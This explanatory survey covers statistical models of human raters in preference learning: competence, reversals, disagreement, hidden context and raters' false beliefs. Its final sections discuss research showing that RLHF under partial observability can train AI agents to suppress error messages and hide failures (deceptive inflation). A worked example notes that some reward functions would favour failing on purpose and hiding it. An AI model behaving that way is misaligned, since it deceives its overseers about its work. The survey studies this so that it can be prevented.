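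Their results on real data suggest that modelling competence alone is often too simple. They fitted three models to four datasets in which judges compare language models, then used the fitted models to predict held-out choices.

| Dataset | Plain Bradley-Terry | With competence | With competence and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
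| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| In-house dataset | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Letting judges differ only in competence barely improved the predictions, but allowing structured disagreement improved them a lot on three of the four datasets. These are predictions of new choices, so the improvement can't come simply from the extra parameters fitting the old ones. On Chatbot Arena, one AI judge, GLM-4.5-Air, was unusually sensitive to the consensus but also had unusually large disagreements with it, so a developer who looked only at its sensitivity would have overrated it.

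The competence-only model can also get the ranking wrong when raters know different subjects. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, six raters were reliable on maths and three on coding, and each was close to random outside their own subject. The models had no information about the subject of each comparison. The richer model recovered the right ranking in 48 of 50 runs, the competence-only model in 35 and plain Bradley-Terry in none.

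### Raters who sometimes answer in reverse

An older model puts the errors somewhere else. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, in which a rater forms a preference as in the plain Bradley-Terry model and then sometimes reports the opposite. Write g for the reward gap r_i − r_j and η for the chance that the rater answers in the true direction:

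P(i chosen over j) = ησ(g) + (1 − η)σ(−g)

A rater with η = 1 follows Bradley-Terry, one with η = 0.5 picks at random, and one with η = 0 always answers in reverse. Raters modeled with η differ most from those modeled with β on obvious pairs. A Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.9 still gets 10% of these wrong however large the reward gap, as a careless clicker might, while a rater with a positive β almost never gets them wrong.

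*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) uses a similar flipping probability but predicts the true order from the items' features. It also lets the probability vary with the pair.

If the formula for Crowd-BT is exactly right, one rater and three options are enough to find η, apart from its direction. Put each choice rate on a scale from −1 to 1 by setting t = 2P − 1, and set c = 2η − 1. Since 2σ(g) − 1 = tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, the model becomes

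t = c × tanh(g/2)

Let u be tanh(g/2) for the pair A and B, and let v be the same for B and C. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and the tanh of a sum is (u + v)/(1 + uv). Therefore

t_AB = cu,  t_BC = cv,  t_AC = c(u + v)/(1 + uv)

Replacing u with t_AB/c and v with t_BC/c leaves one equation with one unknown, and its solution is

c² = t_AB × t_BC × t_AC / (t_AB + t_BC − t_AC)

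Suppose a rater picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 82%. The values of t are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.64, so c² = 0.1024/0.16 = 0.64 and c is 0.8 or −0.8. If c is 0.8, the rater answers in the true direction 90% of the time. Without the reversals, the three rates would be 75%, 75% and 90%.

Three percentages are enough here to determine both the rater's competence and the size of the reward gaps, which no amount of data from one rater can do in the β model. But all the evidence for reversals comes from one small discrepancy on the third pair, where plain Bradley-Terry predicts that the rater would choose A 84.5% of the time and the rater chose it 82% of the time. An analyst would need about 2,000 choices on each pair to distinguish a difference of that size clearly from sampling error.

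### Other explanations of the same three percentages

Random guessing could also explain the discrepancy. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) models a rater who follows Bradley-Terry with probability q and otherwise picks at random. With q = 0.8, a rate of 75% becomes 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%, and a rate of 90% becomes 82%. Reversing 10% of answers gives the same rates for every possible reward gap, so even unlimited choices can't distinguish a rater who does that from one who guesses on 20% of answers.

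The rater may also make no reversals or guesses but have a different link function. With the Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% more slowly than the logistic curve, two rates of 70% imply 81% for the third pair. The logistic curve implies 84.5%, and a curve between the two gives exactly 82%. The analyst can therefore identify η = 0.9 only by assuming the logistic form.

Ignoring who made each choice can produce the same illusion. Neither of the two raters in the first table ever reverses an answer. If we average their choice rates as if they came from one person, we get about 81%, 68% and 89%. Putting the exact averages into the formula gives c = 0.92, so an analyst would conclude that this imaginary person reverses about 4% of their answers.

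Data from several identified raters can help choose between the models. Raters' values of t are proportional to each other in Crowd-BT, while their log-odds are proportional in the β model. For the two raters in the first table, the ratio of the second rater's t to the first's ranges from 0.53 to 0.70 across the three pairs, so Crowd-BT doesn't fit them. This comparison still assumes the logistic link.

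The choice often matters little for finding the ranking. Jin and colleagues simulated 20 items and nine raters who followed the β model. They scored the fitted rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In the setting with the largest difference in competence and the most data, the β model scored 0.964, Crowd-BT 0.962 and plain Bradley-Terry 0.879.

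Their test with real people gave similar results. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which of two countries had more people. Out of 105 pairs of countries, the β model put 94 in the right order, Crowd-BT 93 and plain Bradley-Terry 92.

### An algorithm for estimating both

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the β model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. They restrict β to between −1 and 1. Finding the best rewards and competences together is hard because they multiply each other inside a logistic function, so the algorithm breaks the problem into easier steps:

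1. Start with every reward at 0 and every competence at 0.8.
2. Give each recorded choice a weight, κ = tanh(z/2)/(2z), where z is the current estimate of β times the gap. The weight is 1/4 when z is 0 and shrinks as z grows. With these weights fixed, the logistic problem becomes a quadratic one.
3. Hold the rewards fixed and update each competence to Σd / (2Σκd²), where d is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one, and the sums run over that rater's choices. A rater who mostly picks lower-reward options gets a negative β.
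4. Hold the competences fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards. Choices by raters with β near 0 have almost no influence, and choices by raters with a negative β count in favour of the rejected option.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, then shift the rewards so that they average 0, rescale them to a standard size and adjust the competences to match. Return to step 2 until the fit stops improving.

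In practice, the algorithm also pulls competences towards 0, which matters most for raters with few choices.

Steps 3 and 4 are an example of matrix sensing, the problem of recovering a table from indirect measurements. The table here has a row for each rater and a column for each option, and each entry is a competence times a reward. Each choice measures the difference between two entries in one row.

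Alternating between two sets of unknowns can get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Shejole and colleagues use the connection above to prove that any such solution is close to the best one for that round, and that the possible error shrinks as the round's target table gets closer to rank one.

The guarantee has three demanding conditions. Rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so with β at most 1, no rater can favour either option more than 55% of the time. No rater's comparisons may form a loop, so somebody who compares A with B and B with C can't also compare A with C. And the measurements must have the restricted isometry property, meaning that for any low-rank table, their total squared size is within 0.5% of the table's.

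With three or more options, the last two conditions contradict each other. Suppose a rater compares only A with B and B with C. If the rater's row is 1, 0 and −1, the squared differences add up to 2 and so do the squared entries. If it is 1, −2 and 1, the squared differences add up to 18 and the squared entries to 6. The measurements respond three times as strongly to the second row, relative to its size, but the theorem allows a discrepancy of about 1%.

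Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only one round at a time. For the whole algorithm, Shejole and colleagues show only that the fit never gets worse and that the estimates settle at a stationary point, which needn't be the best solution. The case for BoRaEM therefore depends on how well it performs.

They tested it on two datasets with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people in photographs was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives Kendall's tau between each fitted ranking and the true ranking.

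| Method | Face ages | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.5754 | 0.3407 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5787 | 0.3779 |
| β model, Jin and colleagues' algorithm | 0.5793 | 0.3688 |
| β model, BoRaEM | 0.5795 | 0.3698 |

On face ages, modelling competence hardly improves accuracy. BoRaEM puts 79.2% of pairs in the right order and plain Bradley-Terry 79.0%, probably partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large, known age difference. On reading passages the gain is larger, but Crowd-BT does best. Workers there made only about 19 choices each, which is very little data for estimating competence. BoRaEM's clearest advantage is speed. On face ages it took about 7 seconds, compared with 83 for Jin and colleagues' algorithm and 138 for Crowd-BT.

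Estimating competence matters much more when many raters are bad. Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data until they made up 44% of all raters. In separate tests, the spammers chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen, or deliberately gave the wrong answer, and a final test mixed all three. BoRaEM and Jin and colleagues' methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley-Terry got much worse. But the original workers were still the majority in every test.

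### The sign still comes from outside

Step 5 of the algorithm fixes the shift and scale of the rewards but not their sign. If every reward and every competence changes sign, the rewards still average 0 and have the same overall size, and the choices are just as probable. The starting values determine which of the two solutions the algorithm reaches, and starting every rater's competence at 0.8 amounts to assuming that most raters are better than chance.

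Shejole and colleagues tried starting values from −1 to 1 and report that β and −β give identical performance, which they attribute to this symmetry. But equal probability doesn't mean equal accuracy, because a start at −0.8 gives the exact reverse of the ranking from 0.8, and a ranking and its reverse can't agree equally well with people's true ages. Something other than the choices must have set the sign before scoring, such as a rule for flipping the result or a score that ignores direction.

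Other methods make the same assumption through constraints or starting values. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* requires every competence to be positive. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which also estimates the reliability of AI judges, starts from random values between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues require the average sensitivity to be 1. Jin and colleagues start every rater at 1 and note that a change of sign would reverse the ranking without affecting the fit.

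To measure what happens when the assumption is false, Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters judging pairs drawn from 100 objects. They started Crowd-BT with each rater's η set either to 1 or to the rater's score on five gold pairs, which have known answers. The table shows the share of pairs each method ordered correctly.

| Average η | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone starts at 1 | Crowd-BT, starts from gold pairs |
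|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |
| 0.17 | 14% | 12% | 88% |

When most raters were usually wrong, Crowd-BT without gold pairs put only 11% or 12% of pairs in the right order. It had recovered most of the ordering, but in reverse. Flipping its rankings would have made them 88% or 89% correct, about as good as those from the version with gold pairs. It did worse than plain Bradley-Terry because it reproduced the raters' shared error more accurately.

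Having mostly reliable raters doesn't always prevent this when data are scarce. In one of Jin and colleagues' simulations, three of the nine raters answered in reverse and each rater judged about a fifth of the possible comparisons. Kendall's tau for the β model averaged 0.71 over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. With no reversed raters, the average was 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.05. We would expect the lower average and wider spread if about six of the 100 runs with reversed raters had returned the correct ranking in reverse order.

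Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without expert answers could make gold pairs from the data, for example by trusting any pair on which more than 10 raters voted and at least 90% agreed. This may give the algorithm a better start when most raters judge well, but agreement can't establish the sign of β, as the Linda problem shows. A single pair with an independently known answer can establish it for all the raters, if their comparisons overlap enough to show who contradicts whom and nobody's β changes sign between questions.

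## Telling different values apart from mistakes

People who compare the same two answers can disagree because they want different things. A model that assumes all raters share one reward can't represent this difference, and if it fits one rater poorly, the poor fit doesn't show whether that rater has different values or is making mistakes.

Suppose many anonymous raters compare answers A and B, and 80% of the choices favour A. A fifth of the raters might value B more, with everyone choosing accurately, or every rater might value A more but choose wrongly a fifth of the time. The choices fit both explanations equally well, but the difference matters to a developer, who might offer B to the people who prefer it in the first case but would have nobody to offer it to in the second.

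### Asking the same question again

The developer could ask each rater the same question again. Raters who never err will give the same answer both times, whichever answer they value. Raters who err a fifth of the time will repeat their answer only if they are right twice or wrong twice, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases if the errors are independent.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general measure. Two different raters disagree 32% of the time whether a fifth of raters value B or all of them value A and sometimes slip. Subtracting the rate at which raters disagree with themselves leaves 32 points in the first case and zero in the second. The remainder equals twice the variance, across raters, of the chance of picking A, so it measures how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between raters.

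They also consider raters who have no preference but must choose anyway. This adds more ways to reach 80%:

| Explanation | Picks A | Same answer twice | Picks B three times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth value B, nobody errs | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| Everyone values A and errs 20% of the time | 80% | 68% | 1% |
| 11% value B, everyone errs 11% of the time | 80% | 80% | 8% |
| 60% value A and never err, 40% have no preference and guess | 80% | 80% | 5% |
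| Everyone values A, but a fifth misread the instructions and always pick B | 80% | 100% | 20% |

A self-agreement rate of 80% could mean that some raters value B or that many have no preference. A third round of answers separates these explanations, because they predict different rates of picking B three times. If there are only two kinds of rater, three independent answers per rater are enough in general, for the same reason that three raters are enough in the Dawid-Skene model. Here the rater's type replaces the hidden label, and the three occasions replace the three raters. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026), an economics paper, also uses choices on three occasions to work out how people choose between options they can't rank.

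A "no preference" button is a more direct way to find raters who are guessing. Saravanan and colleagues prove that combining this button with repeated questions determines the average lean towards A, the amount of stable disagreement and the share of responses with no preference. But it doesn't show whether raters pressed the button because the answers were equally good, or because they were unable to compare them or unwilling to try.

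### Mistakes that persist

The last row of the table matches the first in every column. A rater who misreads the instructions or lacks relevant information can make the same mistake every time, and then no number of repeats will distinguish the mistake from a value. Saravanan and colleagues accept that the stable differences their measure detects between raters may be differences in values or only in how raters understood the task.

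*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of instructions that ask for the more "helpful" answer. One rater takes this to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both raters can be perfectly consistent, and the remedy is clearer instructions rather than a different chatbot for each of them.

Errors can also persist because raters remember their earlier answers and repeat them. When raters instead have no settled view and put one together from whatever catches their attention that day, their answers change, but it isn't obvious that either answer was a mistake.

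These problems matter if developers reward consistency. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses contracts that tie raters' pay to how often they give the same answer when an item is repeated, as an alternative to checking their answers against an expert's. Such a contract discourages random clicking, but a rater could satisfy it by always picking the longer response.

### How often raters agree with themselves

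Few preference datasets contain repeat judgments of the same pair by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes some. Participants compared two answers to each question from their own ChatGPT histories, one that used stored personal information and one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

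The match with the 68% in our example is a coincidence, and with so few judgments the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Agreement was 74% when the participant had first called one answer "much" better, and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. If every disagreement was a reversal and the errors were independent and equally likely within each group, these figures imply error rates of about 15% and 29%. Some disagreements may have been milder than reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". Still, participants often changed their minds about what they themselves wanted, even though the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences.

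Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in scores rather than pairwise choices. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions when a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a standard greeting. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, people's scores for two wordings of the same request differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

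Dropping inconsistent raters can change whose values the data represent. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters may have judged badly, or they may have been more tolerant people who found the questions harder. The scale could also explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

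### Whose preference is stronger

Now let each rater s have their own reward r_s as well as their own β_s:

P(rater s chooses i over j) = σ(β_s(r_s(i) − r_s(j)))

As before, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. When all raters share a reward, the same constant must apply to everyone. Here each rater has their own reward, so the constant can differ between raters, and the choices don't show whether one person's preference is stronger than another's.

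In the earlier example, the developer chose the wrong answer because they assumed that both raters had β = 1 when adding up their rewards. Asking those raters the same question a thousand more times would give a more precise estimate of their log-odds, but it wouldn't reveal their β values.

If every β is positive and constant, the developer can still learn each person's ranking of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. That is enough to personalise a chatbot, count how many people prefer A, or find an answer that everybody likes better than another, but not to add up gains and losses across people. A common workaround is to rescale each person's rewards so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, but this assumes that the gap between worst and best is equally large for everybody.

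### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case with very unequal stakes. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most customers and badly hurts the students who need the money.

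A customer's income is an example of hidden context, which is anything that affects choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Suppose 80% of customers value other content more by 1, and the other 20%, who are low-income students, value the grant information more by 10. The average reward gap is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 in favour of the grant information. If the students valued it more by only 2, the average gap would be 0.4 in favour of the other content. If everyone picks what they value more, 80% of choices favour the other content in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such choices can always rank options by their average reward, even with unlimited data.

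They also show that if raters compare all pairs equally often, a standard reward model instead ranks options by Borda count, which is the average chance that raters pick an option over each of the others. This matches the ranking by average reward if the hidden influences are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, with mild conditions on that distribution. Ordinary random errors can meet this requirement, but income doesn't, because it affects how much people value the grant information far more than how much they value other content.

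Borda count also depends on which options the developer chooses to compare. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated rewards for groups of respondents to 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. For 306 of these questions, they could change the Borda ranking just by varying how often each option appeared in the comparisons.

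As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of possible rewards to each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When one version of the method was trained only on the helpfulness data, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in reward. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The method had therefore detected the mixture of goals without being given any information about it. But hidden context, as they define it, includes irrationality and noise as well as different values. A wide range of rewards is therefore a reason to investigate, and doesn't show which of these caused it.

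### Learning the average reward

The Pell Grant example assumes that people never err. If they do, and the analyst knows β, their error rates give some information about how strong their preferences are. Shirali and colleagues ask whether this information is enough to learn the average reward. They divide people into types, each with its own reward, and assume all types have the same link function and the same β. This assumption makes the strength of preferences comparable across types. Only a constant in each type's rewards remains unknown, and it doesn't affect how the average ranks the answers.

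Even so, anonymous choices aren't enough to rank answers by average reward. Suppose β = 1, four-fifths of raters value B more by 0.5, and the rest value A more by 5. A wins 0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 99% = 50% of comparisons, and its average reward is higher by 0.6. If we swap A and B, B's average reward is higher by 0.6, but the split is still 50–50. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any continuous link, no method using a bounded number of anonymous choices can guarantee to rank answers by average reward even slightly better than chance.

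Linking each label to one other label from the same person is enough for an approximate correction. The linked labels show how much the chance of picking A varies between people, which is the same stable disagreement that repeated questions measure. The developer can use this variation to estimate the variance of the reward gap and adjust the training formula. The two labels can be for different questions, but the developer then relies on a fitted model to predict how a person would answer the same question twice.

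An exact method requires a label from every type on every pair. Its key step is to keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a type with reward gap g picks A are e^g. If the types choose independently, the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B are these odds multiplied together:

P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = e^(g_1) × e^(g_2) × … = e^(g_1 + g_2 + …)

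The log-odds among unanimous votes therefore equal the sum of the reward gaps. Suppose three equally common types have gaps of 4, −1.5 and −1.5, which add up to 1 in favour of A. A wins only 45% of the pooled choices, so they favour B. A wins 73% of the unanimous votes, which gives the correct log-odds of 1.

The drawback is that the developer throws away all but the unanimous votes, which make up only 4.5% of the votes in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every exact method that trains the language model directly on the votes must discard the disagreements. A developer can use those votes by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

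Both of these exact approaches assume that β is the same for everyone. If β varies, the log-odds of a unanimous vote equal the sum of β × gap over the types, so a type that chooses twice as consistently counts twice as much. Knowing who gave each label removes the anonymity, but it still doesn't let us compare how strong different types' preferences are.

### Finding types of rater in anonymous choices

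Pooled choices can sometimes show that no single reward fits. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If one rater produced this cycle, it would show that some of the choices didn't follow a fixed reward. Pooled data can show the same cycle even if no rater makes a mistake, because three equally large groups with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would produce exactly these percentages.

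Working out which groups are present is harder. Every pair of answers splits 50–50 if half the raters rank them A-B-C and half C-B-A, but also if half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B. B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the raters in the second. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that infinitely many mixtures of groups can produce the same percentages. They look for any small set of rewards that reproduces the observed splits, rather than trying to find the real groups.

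Stronger assumptions make the groups identifiable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, assume exactly two types of rater, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. With n options, the unknowns are n − 1 reward gaps for each type and the share of raters in the first type. Four options give 7 unknowns but only 6 pairs to observe, while five give 9 unknowns and 10 pairs. They prove that five or more options are enough to recover both sets of rewards and the share, apart from which type is called the first.

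The theorem establishes generic identifiability, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes from strict identifiability. Generic identifiability can fail for exceptional combinations of rewards, provided that these make up a negligible fraction of all combinations. One exception is two types with identical rewards, because the data can't determine each type's share. Types that are merely similar are identifiable in principle, but separating them would take an enormous amount of data. The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result of Shirali and colleagues because they require a method to work for every set of rewards with a limited number of choices.

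If the method succeeds, the developer learns that, say, 80% of raters follow one set of rewards and 20% another. Each estimated reward is still the underlying reward multiplied by β, so the developer can't compare the strength of the two groups' preferences. The results also don't show whether the smaller group has unusual tastes or a shared misconception.

### When a rater's standards shift

All of these methods treat a rater's values as fixed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that those values may drift as the rater works. Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper calls the change in the rater a rater state shift, and calls it a confound when it affects the recorded choices.

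A simple model illustrates how such a shift would affect the trained system. Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from raters in a shifted state, which raises their chance of picking the more comforting answer by δ. The chance across all labels then rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53–47, and the fitted reward gap grows by about 0.12. If the penalty weight in RLHF is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. Collecting more labels won't remove the shift, even if the raters' states are independent.

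The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured f or δ. The paper offers no direct evidence that preference raters change in this way, and relies mainly on reports of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material. It makes five predictions, including that a rater's taste for validating answers grows with their total exposure to distressing content. Testing this prediction requires records that only the companies hold. The planned pilot study would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model, on 200 prompts. It would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether raters' states caused any differences.

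A developer could test for drift more directly by repeating some pairs early and late in a session, with the rest of the work in random order. The timing of repeats matters even without such a test. A rater is probably in the same mood for two answers given ten minutes apart, so the effect of a temporary mood will look like a stable value. If the answers are weeks apart, the mood will probably have passed, and its effect will look like noise.

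Even clear evidence of drift would not show whether raters' values or their judgment had changed. The paper's equations make the reward depend on the rater's state, which treats a strained rater as really valuing comfort more. An analyst could instead keep the reward fixed and add a bias that grows with strain and favours comforting answers. The two models would predict exactly the same choices.

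## When raters judge from false or incomplete information

Some raters choose consistently by their own values but are wrong about what they are judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed on video to be holding it, and the raters approved. An analyst who knew what the raters believed could correctly treat their approval as evidence that they valued grasping. Knowing raters' beliefs may still not reveal everything they value, because some of it may never affect their choices.

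### Two results that look the same

Suppose a rater reviews the work of an AI coding assistant. A task can end in success, a visible failure with an error message, or a hidden failure that looks exactly like a success. The rater believes 90% of results that look successful are real successes.

Say a success is worth 1 to this rater, a hidden failure −9 and a visible failure −1. A result that looks good is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0 in the rater's eyes. That is 1 more than a visible failure, so with β = 1 the rater picks the good-looking result 73% of the time. Other rewards predict the same choices:

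| Success | Hidden failure | Visible failure | Expected value of a good-looking result | Chance of choosing it over a visible failure | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −1 | 0 | 73% | Success |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 73% | Success or hidden failure |
| −1 | 9 | −1 | 0 | 73% | Hidden failure |

The assistant's best response to failure differs under these rewards. With rewards of 1 for success, −9 for a hidden error and −1 for a shown error, showing the error is better than hiding it by 8. With 0, 0 and −1, hiding it is better by 1. With −1, 9 and −1, the assistant should fail on purpose and hide the error.

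If the analyst knows β and the 90%, the choices still determine only one number:

0.9 × success + 0.1 × hidden failure − visible failure = 1

This sum stays the same if the value of success falls by 1 and the value of a hidden failure rises by 9. More choices of the same kind can't separate the two values, because the rater never reacts to a difference they can't see.

Adding a less convincing kind of result would help the analyst tell these sets of rewards apart. If some results come with a patchy log, the rater might believe that only half of them are real successes. With rewards of 1, −9 and −1, such a result is worth −4 to the rater, who picks it over a visible failure 5% of the time. With rewards of 0, 0 and −1, the rater picks it 73% of the time, and with −1, 9 and −1, 99% of the time. The analyst now has two equations and can solve for both unknown gaps. A second rater with the same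 rewards and β but a different known belief would also provide the second equation. More raters with the same 90% belief would not, however many there were.

### The belief matrix

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out the general case. They consider AI systems that act over several steps while the rater sees only part of what happens (partial observability). The full course of events is a state sequence, and its return, G, is the total reward of its states, with later rewards possibly discounted. From an observation, the rater forms a belief about which sequence produced it.

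The belief matrix B has a row for each observation and a column for each sequence. Each entry is the probability that the rater gives to that sequence after seeing that observation. For the coding assistant, leaving out the patchy logs, it is

| What the rater sees | Success | Hidden failure | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good-looking result | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| An error message | 0 | 0 | 1 |

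Multiplying B by the list of returns gives BG, the return that the rater expects for each observation. The rater then follows the Bradley-Terry model with these expected returns in place of rewards:

P(o chosen over o′) = σ(β((BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)))

The choices therefore reveal only the result of applying B to the returns, and anything that B maps to zero is lost. One example is the list (1, −9, 0), since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. This list is the difference between the rewards (1, −9, −1) and (0, 0, −1), so the choices can't distinguish them.

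The main theorem assumes that the analyst knows B and β, that the rater follows the formula exactly, and that the analyst knows the choice probabilities for every pair of observations. Another return function G̃ then predicts the same probabilities as the true G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant, and ker B is the set of return functions that B maps to zero. The matrix Γ adds up the rewards of the states in each sequence, so im Γ is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the ambiguity. The choices determine G up to a constant exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero.

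The proof uses the fact that the logistic function gives different probabilities for different gaps. If G and G̃ produce the same choice probabilities, they must also produce the same gaps between expected returns, so those returns can differ only by a constant. Each row of B sums to 1, so B leaves constants unchanged. G̃ must therefore equal G plus a constant and a term that B maps to zero.

The set im Γ matters because it can let the analyst recover information that B seems to lose. In one of their examples, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose a rater who sees a one-step gap thinks the first state is 80% likely, and a rater who sees a two-step gap thinks the two states are equally likely. Each state has the same reward however long it lasts, so the two gaps give different weighted averages of the same two rewards, and the analyst can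 solve for both rewards.

### Treating the rater as fully informed

Developers usually fit a reward model to the full record of what the system did, as if the rater had seen it all. If each sequence always produces the same observation, the fitted model scores each sequence by the return the rater expected after seeing that observation. For the coding assistant, this gives 0 for a success, 0 for a hidden failure and −1 for a visible failure, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its failures.

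When the developer collects the labels, a rater may correctly believe that 90% of good-looking results are successes. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly would judge its average performance correctly. But training changes how the system behaves, and the labels still reflect the rater's earlier belief.

They also prove that, for any policy, the rater's average overestimation of returns minus their average underestimation equals apparent performance minus true performance. Suppose training replaces the policy that is truly best with one that only looks best. Apparent performance rises and true performance falls, so the difference grows. Either overestimation has risen, which they call deceptive inflation, or underestimation has fallen at the cost of worse results, which they call overjustification. Both can happen together, and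 neither requires intent on the system's part.

In their example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit for graphics chips. Trying to install CUDA is worth 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, which makes a failure worth −6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one.

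Standard training produces an agent that suppresses errors whenever the rater thinks the chance that a silent log hides a failure is below 5/6, or about 83%. A visible failure lowers the rater's evaluation by 5, while a silent log lowers it by 6 times that chance. So the agent learns to suppress errors even if the rater thinks four in five silent logs hide a failure.

A rater's suspicion can also lead to worse behavior. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%. The agent should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1. Standard training instead makes it attempt the CUDA installation with full logging, for an average return of −2.5, because this rater prefers a logged failure to no log output.

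### Modelling the rater's beliefs

One remedy is to include the belief matrix in the formula when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the installation task. Standard training led to the wrong policy in all four, while the corrected method led to the right one in three.

The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the choices left some ambiguity there too. In the version where the corrected method failed, the agent still suppressed errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so one can infer only the average reward of the two kinds of success from the choices. A reward function that greatly favours success with suppressed errors fits the data perfectly. The conditions were also very favourable, with tiny environments, exact choice probabilities and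 a belief matrix that the researchers wrote themselves.

Modelling beliefs correctly can even make the result worse. The rewards −1, 9 and −1 fit the coding rater's choices and beliefs, but a system trained on them would aim for hidden failures. The standard method at least treats a hidden failure as no better than a success. The theorem shows which returns are possible, but the developer still needs another reason to choose one, or a cautious way to act without knowing which is right.

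Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in specifying the raters' beliefs, B, causes at most a proportional error in the returns. The constant of proportionality can be large, however, if different observations lead to nearly the same beliefs.

Suppose the coding rater thinks a good-looking result has a 90% chance of being a real success, and a result with a patchy log an 88% chance. If a success is worth 1, a hidden failure −9 and a visible failure −1, the patchy result is worth −0.2 on average. In principle, an analyst who knows both percentages can recover all the gaps between the rewards from the rater's choices. But if the analyst thinks the 88% is 91%, the same choices imply that a success is worth −2 and a hidden failure 18 (keeping a visible failure at −1), so a three-percentage-point error makes the rater seem to prefer hidden failures to successes.

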